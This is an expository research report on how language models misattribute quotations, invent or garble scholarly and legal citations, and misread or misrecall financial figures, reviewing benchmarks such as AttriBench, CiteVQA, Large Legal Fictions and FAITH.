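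AttriBench, from *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), is the largest test of attribution from memory discussed here. Berman, Chang and colleagues built it to compare groups of equally famous authors. They started with 500,000 quotations, kept those of 5 to 30 words, and dropped any that appeared under more than one name. They measured fame by the logarithm of the number of Google results for the author's name. For each Black woman in the collection, they looked for a Black man, a White woman and a White man of similar fame, and took the same number of quotations from each of the four.

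The resulting dataset has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. A typical author has about 107,000 Google results, and the four groups' averages differ by less than half a percent. A second dataset of 7,656 quotations compares Asian, Black, Latino and White authors in the same way. A manual check of 200 quotations found two with the wrong author, so misattributed quotations in the data can explain very little of the results below.

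Berman and colleagues tested 11 models without web search and limited answers to one sentence. They turned reasoning off, except in GPT-OSS-120B, where they used the lowest setting. They used a direct prompt, which asked for the quotation's author, and an indirect prompt, which asked for a brief summary of the quotation's context and left naming the author optional.

With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7 percent of the quotations in the first dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. At least six of the 11 models were right less than 10 percent of the time. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 was right for only 13.0 percent. Kimi-K2.5, an open model, did worse than GPT-5.1 with the direct prompt but better with the indirect one.

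Berman and colleagues also published how often each model named nobody. The four groups are the same size, so the share of quotations for which a model named the wrong person is the share it did not attribute correctly minus the plain average of those rates. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three columns are percentages of all the quotations.

| Model and prompt | Right author | Wrong author | No author | Right, when the model named someone |
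|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7 | 60.3 | 13.0 | 31 |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0 | 29.2 | 57.8 | 31 |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5 | 66.5 | 11.0 | 25 |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 25 |

GPT-5.1 rarely declined, even though it was wrong more than twice as often as it was right. Berman and colleagues infer from the lower scores on the indirect prompt that models often have the correct name available and leave it out. The last column shows that the models left out right and wrong names in about equal proportion. The names they gave were not right more often, as they would have been if the models had omitted names mainly when unsure. However, the scoring software looked for any name that resembled an author's, so it could have counted some other people mentioned in a summary of the context as wrong authors.

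In all 11 models, accuracy rose with the author's fame, and the relation was strongest in the best models. To check that Google results were a reasonable stand-in for training text, Berman and colleagues counted the authors' names in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. The two measures correlated strongly, at 0.85 and 0.77 in the two datasets.

This fits the rarity explanation, but fame measures how often an author's name appears, not how often the quotation does. Fame could also help when a model doesn't remember the quotation, because a model that guesses will tend to name famous people, and those guesses are right more often when the author is famous. Berman and colleagues note that a model may also infer the author from the kind of thing a person would say.

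For 3,188 of the quotations, the researchers counted Google results that contained both the full quotation and the author's name. The median was about 30 to 36, depending on the group. Many of these quotations are therefore rare even though their authors are not, which helps to explain the low scores. The researchers used the counts to compare the groups, not to predict accuracy, so they did not measure how a quotation's frequency relates to correct attribution.

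Accuracy differed between groups despite the matching. In GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for White men than for any other group, and it was consistently lowest for Black women. In nine of the 11 models, accuracy was at least twice as high for White authors as for either Asian or Latino authors. The number of pages containing both the quotation and its author does not seem to explain the differences, since Black women averaged slightly more such pages than White men.

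Name counts therefore do not fully explain the error pattern. Models may guess in proportion to who is usually quoted. In the original collection, 82 percent of authors were White and 64 percent were men. If training data is similarly skewed, an uncertain model would be right most often by naming a White man. AttriBench does not test this explanation, and differences between the groups that are not captured by Google counts could also contribute.

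Berman and colleagues then repeated the test with five quotations and their authors added to the prompt, including the quotation being tested. Accuracy on the direct prompt became nearly perfect. The failures in the first test were therefore mostly failures of recall, since the same models could give the correct name when it was in the prompt.

Some models still failed to name the supplied author when given the indirect prompt. GPT-5.1 failed about 4 percent of the time in every group of the first dataset. Llama 4 Maverick's failure rate ranged from 15 percent for White men to 26 percent for Black women. These failures almost disappeared when the prompt asked the models to mention the author "if relevant". The failures therefore seem to reflect what the models included in a short summary more than what they could report.

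AttriBench tests models without search and with little or no reasoning, and newer models may do better. It also gives the model an exact quotation and asks who said it. A user who asks what Judge Oduya said about cargo needs the model to do the reverse and produce every word of the quotation.

### Producing a quotation

Xiao and colleagues tested whether models can produce genuine quotations. They gave models 600 passages in English and Chinese, each with a gap, and asked for a suitable famous quotation to fill it. They scored separately whether the quotation was real and whether it matched the author or source named in the passage.

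GPT-4o produced real quotations 79 percent of the time, but only 23 percent matched the named source. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest match rate, at 39 percent. Two small Llama 2 models invented more than half of their quotations. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its share of real quotations to 83 percent, but its match rate stayed about the same, at 22 percent.

The models could use any quotation and tended to pick common ones, so the 79 percent probably overstates how well GPT-4o could reproduce a sentence that someone else had chosen. The second score does not distinguish between a sentence credited to the wrong person and a real sentence that had nothing to do with the person the passage named, so it is not a misattribution rate. It does suggest that recalling a genuine sentence is easier than recalling one from a particular source.

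In a further test, software retrieved quotations from a database of 32,022 entries and gave them to the model with the author or source attached. Both scores rose to 100 percent, largely because the scoring looked quotations up in the same database first. When annotators checked samples of 100 entries from the database's three parts, between one and three entries in each sample failed.

### Scholarly references

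References have the same structure as attributed quotations, with an exact title, named authors and a place of publication, but they are much easier to check. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses them as a "model organism" for studying hallucination. The researchers had a model generate a reference and then asked it questions about the reference, such as who wrote it. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists of authors for references they had invented, but often recalled the authors accurately for real ones. A researcher could therefore identify many invented references without using an outside source.

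Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined which parts of a reference a model recalls. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, and checked all 100 by hand in Google Scholar. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors in the details, and 17 matched no known paper.

The number of times other publications had cited a paper served as a stand-in for how often its details appeared in the training data. Niimi then measured how closely each generated record resembled the real one, using software that represents texts as lists of numbers and compares them. Over 81 real papers, this similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line is:

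similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Based on the correlation, the predicted similarity is 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Records with serious errors can still score fairly high. One scored 0.80 even though the model had invented its co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers. The correlation excludes the 17 invented papers, which have no citations to count, so it describes how accurate the details are in references to real papers, not how likely the model is to invent a paper.

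Niimi identifies two thresholds in citation count. Near 90 citations, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores, the model begins to shift from assembling plausible details to recalling a specific record. Niimi places the start of nearly word-for-word recall near 1,200 citations.

A citation count above the second threshold did not guarantee an accurate record in this sample. Niimi set the threshold at the lowest count among a cluster of nearly perfect records, but other records above it contain obvious errors. For a retrieval paper with 12,218 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the right title and first author but the wrong journal, year and pages. It gave a well-known image generation paper with 19,612 citations a title that sounds like a survey article. Niimi attributes this to interference between similar records, much like the overshadowing of rare facts by common ones.

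Within the 68 partly wrong records, as citation counts rose, titles and first authors became more accurate sooner than other details did. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning a paper's title and first author in many kinds of text, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. If quotations follow the same pattern, a model will often give a famous line and its speaker correctly but get the occasion wrong, as in the Broussard example.

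The accuracy of the publication year was unrelated to a paper's citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a plausible year from the topic. The model may instead have copied the year from the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four records that Niimi presents as typical errors are dated 2023, but none of the real papers is from that year.

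These findings also limit the consistency check that Agrawal and colleagues proposed. If a model recalls a real paper's title but not its co-authors, its answers about the authors may vary between attempts, and the check could wrongly flag the paper as invented. This would happen most often with little-cited papers.

Niimi's sample is small and covers one model and one field. GPT-4.1 also chose the references itself, as did the models in Smith and colleagues' study, which matters more for the rarity explanation. GPT-4.1 mostly listed well-cited papers, with a median citation count of 818, and the results might be considerably worse for a user who asked for the details of a particular obscure paper. The prompt allowed the model to leave uncertain fields blank but did not invite it to return fewer than five papers, so some of the 17 inventions may have resulted from the request for five.

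### Wrong passages and missing speakers

Rarity in the training data cannot easily explain attribution errors when the model has been given the source. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution under this condition with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages. The 20 models received images of the pages and had to return an answer and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported it. The researchers removed questions that a strong model could answer without seeing the documents. They then masked one element at a time and counted it as essential evidence if a model failed without it.

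Under their main measure, strict attributed accuracy, an answer counted only if it was correct and the model cited suitable evidence. A box that did not exactly match the reference still counted if a judging model found that it supported the answer. The first column below is the average grade for the answers, from 0 to 100, and the second is the percentage of questions where the response met both conditions.

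| Model | Answer grade | Strict attributed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models answered about equally well but differed greatly in how often they cited the right evidence. Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong citation an "attribution hallucination". In this report's terms, the answer is faithful to the document, but the claim that the cited passage supports it is an intrinsic hallucination. The gap between the columns only roughly indicates how often this happened, because one column is an average grade and the other is a share of questions.

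Some of the failures could come from difficulty giving coordinates rather than from choosing the wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues argue against this, since slightly misplaced boxes made up only 1 to 5 percent of failures, while citations of the wrong page or element made up 35 to 52 percent. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* adds that Qwen3-VL-235B found the right page in just under 58 percent of cases, compared with over 87 percent for the Gemini 3 models. But in an example from the paper, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly while citing areas that were blank or incomplete, which looks like trouble expressing a location. Asking models to copy out the supporting sentence would separate the two problems better.

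A summary can also repeat a claim without saying who made it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked each tool questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

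A few of the errors were fabricated quotations, but more often the tools overinterpreted the documents. One pattern was to turn a senator's opinion from a hearing into a flat statement about TikTok's dangers. The document supports the claim that the senator said this, but not that it is true, so presenting it as fact is an intrinsic hallucination. Software that looks for matching content in the source could easily miss the change, because every word of the claim may appear there.

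One person judged all the responses, and each tool produced at most 15, so the study is better evidence that this error occurs than of how common it is. The comparison also does not show that citations caused NotebookLM's lower rate, because NotebookLM and ChatGPT retrieved passages, whereas Gemini received all the text at once.

Some misquotations in *The Future of Truth* may also have arisen when a model altered text it had been given. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, published in October, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up and writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, the manuscript already had the correct words when the model changed them, and those errors were intrinsic hallucinations that better recall would not have prevented. Rosenbaum also recalls that the team caught obvious errors, such as dead links and false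 document identifiers, but that some errors that read smoothly survived five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

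## Legal citations and holdings

Court filings leave an unusually good record of invented references and quotations because the other side and the judge can look up every case a lawyer cites. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) recounts that an attorney submitted a brief containing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned two attorneys. Law is also a good test of the rarity explanation because a few landmark cases appear in a great many documents, while most decisions appear in very few.

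### What a legal citation claims

American lawyers cite cases in a standard format. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It has four main parts:

- **Case name:** *Aves v. Shah* identifies the parties.
- **Reporter citation:** the opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A reporter is a series of books that publishes court opinions.
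- **Page reference:** the support for the lawyer's point is on page 767. Lawyers call this a pinpoint citation or "pincite".
- **Court and year:** the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

A legal citation supports a quotation or a statement about the law, often a case's holding, the legal rule on which the court based its decision. A chatbot that writes "In *Hallett*, Judge Oduya held that carriers must inspect sealed cargo" and adds a full citation makes at least six claims: that the case exists, that the volume and page lead to it, that the cited court decided it in the cited year, that Judge Oduya wrote the opinion, that the opinion adopts that rule, and that the rule is on the cited page.

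Training text probably repeats a case's name and citation more consistently than its page references and holding. A later opinion that relies on *Aves* will normally give its name, reporter citation, court and year in nearly the same form, so a case with 500 citing opinions can give a model hundreds of near-identical copies of these details. The page reference changes with the point at issue, and each court describes the holding in its own words. If legal citations follow the same pattern as scholarly references, a model should learn the name of a case well before it learns which page supports which point.

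Some opinions are hard to find. When Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from briefs in federal appeals courts, 2,854 had no match in CourtListener, a free database of opinions. Most of these used the numbering of the subscription services Westlaw or Lexis. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies sometimes lack them. A model trained only on free copies may therefore have had no data linking a sentence to its page.

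### Questions about random federal cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large measurement, sampled 5,000 published cases from each level of the federal courts: the district courts (where most federal lawsuits begin), the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. It tested four models that are now several generations old (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters) on 14 tasks, from confirming that a case exists to stating its holding.

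For nine tasks, the researchers compared the models' answers with existing records. GPT-4 was factually wrong 58 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for GPT-3.5, 72 percent for PaLM 2 and 88 percent for Llama 2. They counted refusals as non-hallucinations.

No database had answers for the other five tasks, which included stating a case's holding. The researchers asked the model each of these questions twice, with some randomness in its output, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. This test misses mistakes that the model repeats, so the measured hallucination rates are minimums. They are also based on only 100 cases per court level.

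The table gives GPT-4's error rates, in percent, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| What is its citation? | 62 | 73 | 61 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 95 | 92 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40 | 49 | not asked |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 92 | 93 | 96 |
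| What is the central holding? (minimum) | 60 | 83 | 77 |

Across all the tasks with known answers, Dahl and colleagues found the fewest errors for the Supreme Court and the most for the district courts. Part of this trend comes from how the questions were written. Only Supreme Court opinions appear in the U.S. Reports, so the citation in the prompt identifies the court. For lower-court cases, the model had to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts. A model that had learned nothing about individual cases could name the right court for every Supreme Court case, but would guess wrong about 92 percent of the time for the courts of appeals and 99 percent for the district courts. GPT-4 also did no better than random guessing when asked whether a court of appeals had affirmed or reversed.

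Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids this problem. The researchers ranked these cases by PageRank, which scores a case higher if other important cases cite it. Errors declined as prominence increased, and in every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that training data represents prominent cases better because other texts cite and discuss them more often. This fits the rarity explanation, but the study did not count training documents, so prominence is only a stand-in for frequency, as page views are in the PopQA study.

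Other comparisons fit the pattern less well. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and nearby states, and on three circuits in the Northeast. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential. Error rates differed modestly, from roughly 68 to 76 percent. Errors were most common on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. The newest cases have had the least time to attract commentary and the oldest the most, so a case's age alone is a poor guide to its coverage.

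Llama 2 attributed far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean. The researchers also asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 84 percent of appeals cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but often only because it denied that the real case or justice existed.

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for any quotation from a given court of appeals opinion, its error rate was zero with no examples in the prompt and 100 percent with three. The examples probably didn't erase what the model knew. Most likely, it declined to quote until the examples indicated that it should answer. If so, neither figure is good evidence of how well it recalls quotations.

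### Citations in drafted documents

Lawyers and people who represent themselves more often ask a chatbot to draft a document than to answer quiz questions about random cases. To test this use, Liu and colleagues took real court filings that contained invented citations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees, lists her reasons, and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

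They gave all 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case, or if the name did not belong to the case at that volume and page. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

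| Model | Share of citations hallucinated |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 releases | about 25 percent |
| Best GPT-4o release (mid-2024) | 1.23 percent |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 6.57 percent |

These rates are far below those Dahl and colleagues reported, mainly because a model drafting a document can choose cases it knows, whereas the earlier study chose cases at random. The rates are minimums because the check does not catch real cases cited for rules they do not contain.

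Even a low rate of invented cases per citation can affect many documents. If a document has ten citations and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one invented case is 94 percent at GPT-3.5's rate, 12 percent at GPT-4o's and 49 percent at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster, which would lower these chances, but newer models put more citations in each document, which raises them.

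*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points to two running lists of such documents reaching the courts, one from Princeton's Polaris Lab and one by Damien Charlotin. Liu and colleagues combined their own research with public datasets such as Charlotin's and found over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, a number that keeps growing. More people are using models, so this growth doesn't show that the models are getting worse. According to a November 2026 news item from Stanford HAI, more than a third of that year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI use.

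The newest model in the drafting experiment is from November 2025, so current models may have quite different rates. Later tests, described below, cover models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they measure how well models check citations, which is a different skill from writing them.

### Rarer cases or a worse model

The models in the drafting experiment also differed in which cases they cited. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case in its documents had been cited over 500 times elsewhere. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. If rarer cases are harder to recall, the shift toward less-cited cases could explain why the hallucination rate rose again after mid-2024.

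Changes in the obscurity of the cases do not match changes in the hallucination rate well. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the cases became more obscure, but the hallucination rate fell by about 95 percent. GPT-4o could apparently cite many more minor cases correctly than GPT-3.5 could. The rate then rose about fivefold between the best GPT-4o release and GPT-5.1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But a GPT-4o release had the lowest median in the experiment, 105, so the typical real case in GPT-5.1's documents was no more obscure than in that release's documents.

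However, an invented case has no citation count, so the median mostly describes the cases that a model got right. If GPT-5.1 tried to cite very obscure cases more often and failed, those attempts would raise its hallucination rate without lowering its median. Longer lists of citations could have the same effect, because a lawyer's fifteenth authority on a point is usually less well known than the first.

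Suppose one model cites ten well-known cases per document and invents 1 percent of them. A second model does equally well on those ten but also cites five obscure cases, of which it invents 18 percent. Its overall rate of invented cases is (10 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.18)/15, or 6.7 percent, although it is no worse than the first model on any kind of case. A drop in quality could produce the same figure. GPT-5.1 might recall less than GPT-4o, or it might recall as much but be more likely to cite a case when uncertain.

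Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking every model to support the same points of law with the same number of citations, and then specifying cases from different levels of prominence. The results published so far do not include this comparison. They show that the rise is real for these prompts and that a shift in the typical case does not explain it, but rarer cases at the obscure end of the list may still be a cause.

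For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) had language models turn each of 1,000 recent US opinions into questions that a lawyer might ask. They then asked 21 models, closed-book, for the specific authorities that the court had cited. The score combines the share of the model's citations that were on the court's list with the share of the list that the model named. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, scored 3.8, about the same as the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B.

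These scores do not measure how often models invent cases. A model could name a real and relevant case that the court did not cite, and the limit of 400 tokens per answer left little room for all the cases a court cited. Another task asked models to identify the case behind an anonymised set of facts. Most models scored around 40 out of 100, which Chen and colleagues describe as partial ability, but their scoring gives 40 points for naming the wrong case, so a model could score 40 without identifying any case correctly.

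The clearest result came from telling three open models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. After this instruction, the proportion of Llama 3.1 8B's low-scoring answers that contained a specific citation fell from 100 percent to 63 percent, but the model's share of correct citations stayed near zero.

### Five types of citation error

An invented case is the easiest type of error to find. From real filings, Liu and colleagues identified five types:

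- **Non-existent citation:** no such case exists. One plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)".
- **Wrong case name:** the name and the reporter citation belong to different cases.
- **Wrong page reference:** the case is right, but the cited page does not support the claim.
- **Misquotation:** the quoted words do not appear in the opinion. One filing attributed a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court case that does not contain it.
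- **Misrepresented content:** the case does not support the claim. One attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff in a defamation case must show, but the opinion does not discuss that question.

To test whether AI can find such errors, they took 1,000 excerpts from appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors into half of them. They changed page references to point to another page of the same opinion and replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms. They also added 300 model-written statements of holdings from the study by Dahl and colleagues, after checking each one by hand and finding only 42 correct.

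They then tested models as agents that could look up citations, open opinions and search the web, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. They published results in May 2026 and a revised set in June, which added Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the percentage of errors each agent found.

| Error | GPT-5 (May) | GPT-5 (June) | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (June) |
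|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Wrong case name | 97.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Wrong page reference | 18.2 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Misquotation | 82.6 | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Wrong page references were the hardest to find in both versions. GPT-5 improved from 18.2 to 52.8 percent. This gain is larger than the stated margins of error of 11 and 16 points, so it probably reflects a change in the test or its scoring. Neither figure is precise, because the test set contains only about 55 errors of this type.

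Missing page numbers explain part of the difficulty. In the June tests, 20 percent of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. If an opinion has text but no page numbers, an agent can confirm that a sentence is in it, but not on which page. Better reasoning would not help unless the agent could find a copy with page numbers.

Gaps in the database also produce false alarms. The test set includes 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent. The better agents looked for other evidence, such as a later court document that cited the same case. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* concludes more generally that the reference database's coverage determines the hallucination rate a study reports. Obscure cases are more likely to be missing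 from such a database, so careless checking could make the link between rarity and hallucination look stronger than it is.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors in the June tests, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code found 63 percent of the errors, and 76 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. A law clerk with little time might prefer Claude Code, even though it misses more errors.

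### Real opinions that models misread

Developers of legal research tools try to prevent invented cases by having the tools retrieve information from legal databases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such commercial tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. These figures are shares of queries, so they are not comparable with the 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, which is a share of citations.

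Retrieval changes the kind of errors a model makes as well as their number. Once the tool has supplied the *Hallett* opinion, a false account of its holding is an intrinsic hallucination rather than an extrinsic one. The model might report a rule that the opinion rejects, present a dissenting judge's view as the court's holding, or treat a lawyer's argument summarised in the opinion as a rule of law.

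Other errors begin with the search. If it returns an opinion that a higher court has since overruled, the model can summarise it faithfully and still get the current law wrong. That would be a factual error but not a hallucination. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) explains that finding the right authority is difficult because the answer can depend on the facts, exceptions, the rank of the rule and how later courts have treated the source. It proposes judging each legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it for the relevant place, date and type of proceeding. By this standard, a dissent and a controlling statute do not support the same claim, even if they contain the same words.

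*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) removed the search step to test how well models read a source they are given. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. The model received the paragraph containing a citation and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim. If the citation gave no page, the model received the whole opinion. Some of the citations were correct. In others, Verma had replaced the case with an unrelated one, or kept the case and changed only the page.

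The 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions. These failures are intrinsic errors, because the models approved a page that did not support the claim. Missing page numbers can't explain them, since the models had the page, and the rarity of the case in the training data can't directly explain them, since the task required no recall.

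Verma found that models tended to approve a wrong page when it was about the same topic as the claim. For example, they might accept a page about remedies in support of a claim about the right to notice, because that page and the correct one come from the same dispute and use the same vocabulary. Memory could also contribute, since a model that has learned what a famous case stands for may approve the citation without relying on the page. One could test this by checking whether models do better with obscure cases than with landmarks, the reverse of the usual pattern.

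Some of the pages labeled as wrong may have supported the claim, since courts often repeat a point. Three legal analysts checked small samples and agreed with the intended labels 88 percent of the time for court opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Labeling errors could therefore explain some of the misses, but probably not most.

Models that caught more citations to the wrong page usually also rejected more correct ones. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61 percent of the wrong pages but rejected 35 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 4 percent of the valid citations but caught 37 percent of the wrong pages. Telling the models specifically to check the cited page raised the share of wrong pages they caught on court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also rejected more valid citations.

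False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, and five give the wrong page. At the rates measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95, so only about one flag in five would be right. Someone would have to read all 15 or so flagged pages, and about two wrong citations would remain in the brief.

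## Financial figures and filings

A wrong financial figure, like a wrong page reference in a legal citation, usually looks as plausible as the right one. US public companies report their figures in annual and quarterly filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Discussions of financial "hallucination" often mix extrinsic errors, in which a model recalls a figure incorrectly, with intrinsic errors, in which it misreads a filing the user supplied. Rarity in the training data could directly explain only the recall errors.

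### Company figures from memory

A company reports new figures every quarter, and they tend to be close to the previous quarter's. Even a famous company's revenue for a particular year may appear in few documents, surrounded by similar numbers for other years. Share prices are even harder for a model to recall correctly because they change constantly.

*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023), an early test, asked four models 560 questions about the highest or lowest price of 70 stocks on four dates in 2022. Two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters got no price exactly right and gave the correct number of whole dollars less than 3 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question. After being shown one example, all four models wrote requests to a price database almost without error.

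Kang and Liu also asked models to explain 160 financial terms whose Wikipedia pages had very few views. Wikipedia supported 65 percent of the statements by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and 90 percent when the model received Wikipedia text with the question. This fits the rarity explanation, although using Wikipedia as both the source and the standard favours the second result. Some other answers that the study counted as errors may not be errors. GPT-4 lost a point for expanding TIF as "time in force" instead of "tax increment financing", but both are real financial terms.

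Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger closed-book test in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*. They compiled 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022. They asked four models every question and several others a sample. They counted an answer within 10 percent of the true figure as correct and any other figure as a hallucination, and recorded replies without a figure separately.

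Llama 3 70B gave correct answers for 54 percent of companies when asked about 2017 but only 6 percent when asked about 1995. Recall also improved with market capitalization, the total value of a company's shares. GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly rose by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase. These results fit the rarity explanation, since large companies and recent years probably receive more coverage online.

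However, GPT-4o's odds of giving a wrong figure also rose, by about 10 percent for each tenfold increase in company size. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the odds rose by about 69 percent. Correct and incorrect figures can both become more common because the models decline to answer less often. A familiar name may make them more likely to answer, as in the Karpathy example. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies, but they did not examine the models' activations.

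The 10 percent margin also counts some wrong answers as correct. Apple's revenue was $265.6 billion in 2018 and $260.2 billion in 2019, so a model that gave the 2018 figure for 2019 would be only 2 percent off and would pass. The researchers found similar trends with margins of 5 and 20 percent, but this answer would pass even at 5 percent. If revenue changes more slowly at large companies than at small ones, the margin also makes models look better at recalling large companies' revenue than they are.

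Accuracy fell for 2021 and 2022, and Shah and colleagues do not explain why. The cause may be a lack of later commentary, as it may be for the newest Supreme Court cases.

Evidence on recall is narrower for finance than for law, because Shah and colleagues asked only about revenue. The newest model they tested, GPT-4.5, dates from February 2025, so current models may do considerably better. The researchers also did not count how often each figure appeared in the training data, so company size is only a stand-in for that frequency.

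### Misreading a filing

Even with the filing in the prompt, a model has to find the right row and column, notice whether the amounts are in thousands or millions, and often do a calculation. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested these skills by hiding figures in the text of annual reports and asking models to recover them from the reports' tables. The main test had 2,406 hidden figures from 453 large companies, with an average of 19 tables per report.

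Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6 percent of the figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9 percent and GPT-4.1 89.2 percent. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 37.0 percent, but would have scored 57.7 percent without its scale errors, such as writing "$150" for $150 million. Zhang and colleagues kept only figures that the three leading models had all judged recoverable, which probably favoured those models. Some models may also have seen these public reports in training, so the test does not fully rule out recall.

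Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations become more complex. The evidence for the longest calculations is weak, because the main test had only ten of them and a smaller human-labelled set had eight. Claude Sonnet 4 got 80 percent of these right in the main test and 37.5 percent in the smaller set. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on simple calculations than on looking up a single number.

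One example shows that a model can copy every number correctly and still give a wrong answer. A fund bought a 90 percent interest in a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping center, and the models had to work out what the fund had paid. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90 percent of the full price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a table to estimate the mortgage, subtracted it from the price and took 90 percent of the remainder, which gave the correct answer of $20.2 million.

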